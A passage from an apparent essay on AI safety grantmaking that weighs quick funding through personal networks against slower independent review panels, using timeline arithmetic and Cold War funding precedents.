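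Stonebraker got a second chance because funding agencies had different purposes. ARPA and the navy's research office saw his work as one more database project, while the NSF and the air force thought it fitted their plans. If a field has six funders who all want the same thing and ask one another for references, a rejected applicant has fewer than six real chances. In AI safety, the British programme comes closest to being a separate system, but its £27 million is small and covers only technical research. American federal agencies still have limited interest in the subject, according to Transformer, so AI safety has no equivalent of the NSF ready to take over.

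AI safety therefore seems to have outgrown personal vetting in technical research before acquiring enough independent funders to replace it. In Dixit's model of trade, communities do worst at this intermediate stage. In policy and advocacy, the field may still be small enough for a grantmaker to know most of the serious people. The lack of alternative funders is the bigger problem there, because rejected applicants have a harder time finding money elsewhere.

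### Whether there is time to change

Many grantmakers would accept much of this and still keep the faster method. They think AI systems that could cause a catastrophe may be only a few years away, so they would rather make somewhat worse choices now than better ones too late. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people with short timelines think the same way about academic publishing: "We can't be standing around writing."

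Whether a slow panel does more good than a quick grantmaker depends on how much time remains and how much better the panel chooses. Suppose a grantmaker relying on references can fund a project in one month, while a panel takes seven months but chooses projects that do 10 per cent more good per month of work. If safety research can help for only three more years, the grantmaker's project gets 35 months of work and does more good than the panel's, whose 29 months are worth about 32 of the grantmaker's. If ten years remain, the panel's project is worth about 124 months against 119, so it does more good. The two break even at about five and a half years. If the panel's projects were only 5 per cent better, the panel would need more than ten years to come out ahead, and Danielle Li's work on medical grants gives some reason to doubt that it would choose better at all.

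So a funder who expects transformative AI within three years has a respectable reason to keep relying on personal judgement. But the delay in the example is partly due to how that particular programme is run, rather than to the method itself. Fast Grants and Coefficient Giving's open call both paid strangers quickly. The delay also matters much less for a renewal, because a panel can assess the next grant while the team is working on the current one.

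Short timelines also make some mistakes worse. If a network is wrong about which research will help, a field with 30 years ahead of it has time to find out and change course, as the study of ape language did, but a field with three years doesn't. That is a reason to fund several different approaches at once, chosen by people who don't share the same assumptions, even if some of those people take longer to decide.

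Critics say the belief that little time remains is one of the views the network passes around. A funder who holds it will put off building a slower system, and if the forecast turns out to be too early, will probably put it off again for the same reason. The belief may still be true, and many people outside the network now hold it too. But a funder could guard against being wrong by committing in advance to set up an outside panel if the expected events have not happened by a set date.

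The cold war was also an emergency, and the US government paid for both methods at once. ARPA's managers made quick decisions about large projects while the NSF's reviewers assessed proposals from individuals. AI safety funders have an unusually good opportunity to do the same. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the British programme took seven months from its launch to its first grants. At that pace, a panel that started work in December 2026 could be ready by July 2027, soon after the new money begins to arrive, without delaying current grants.
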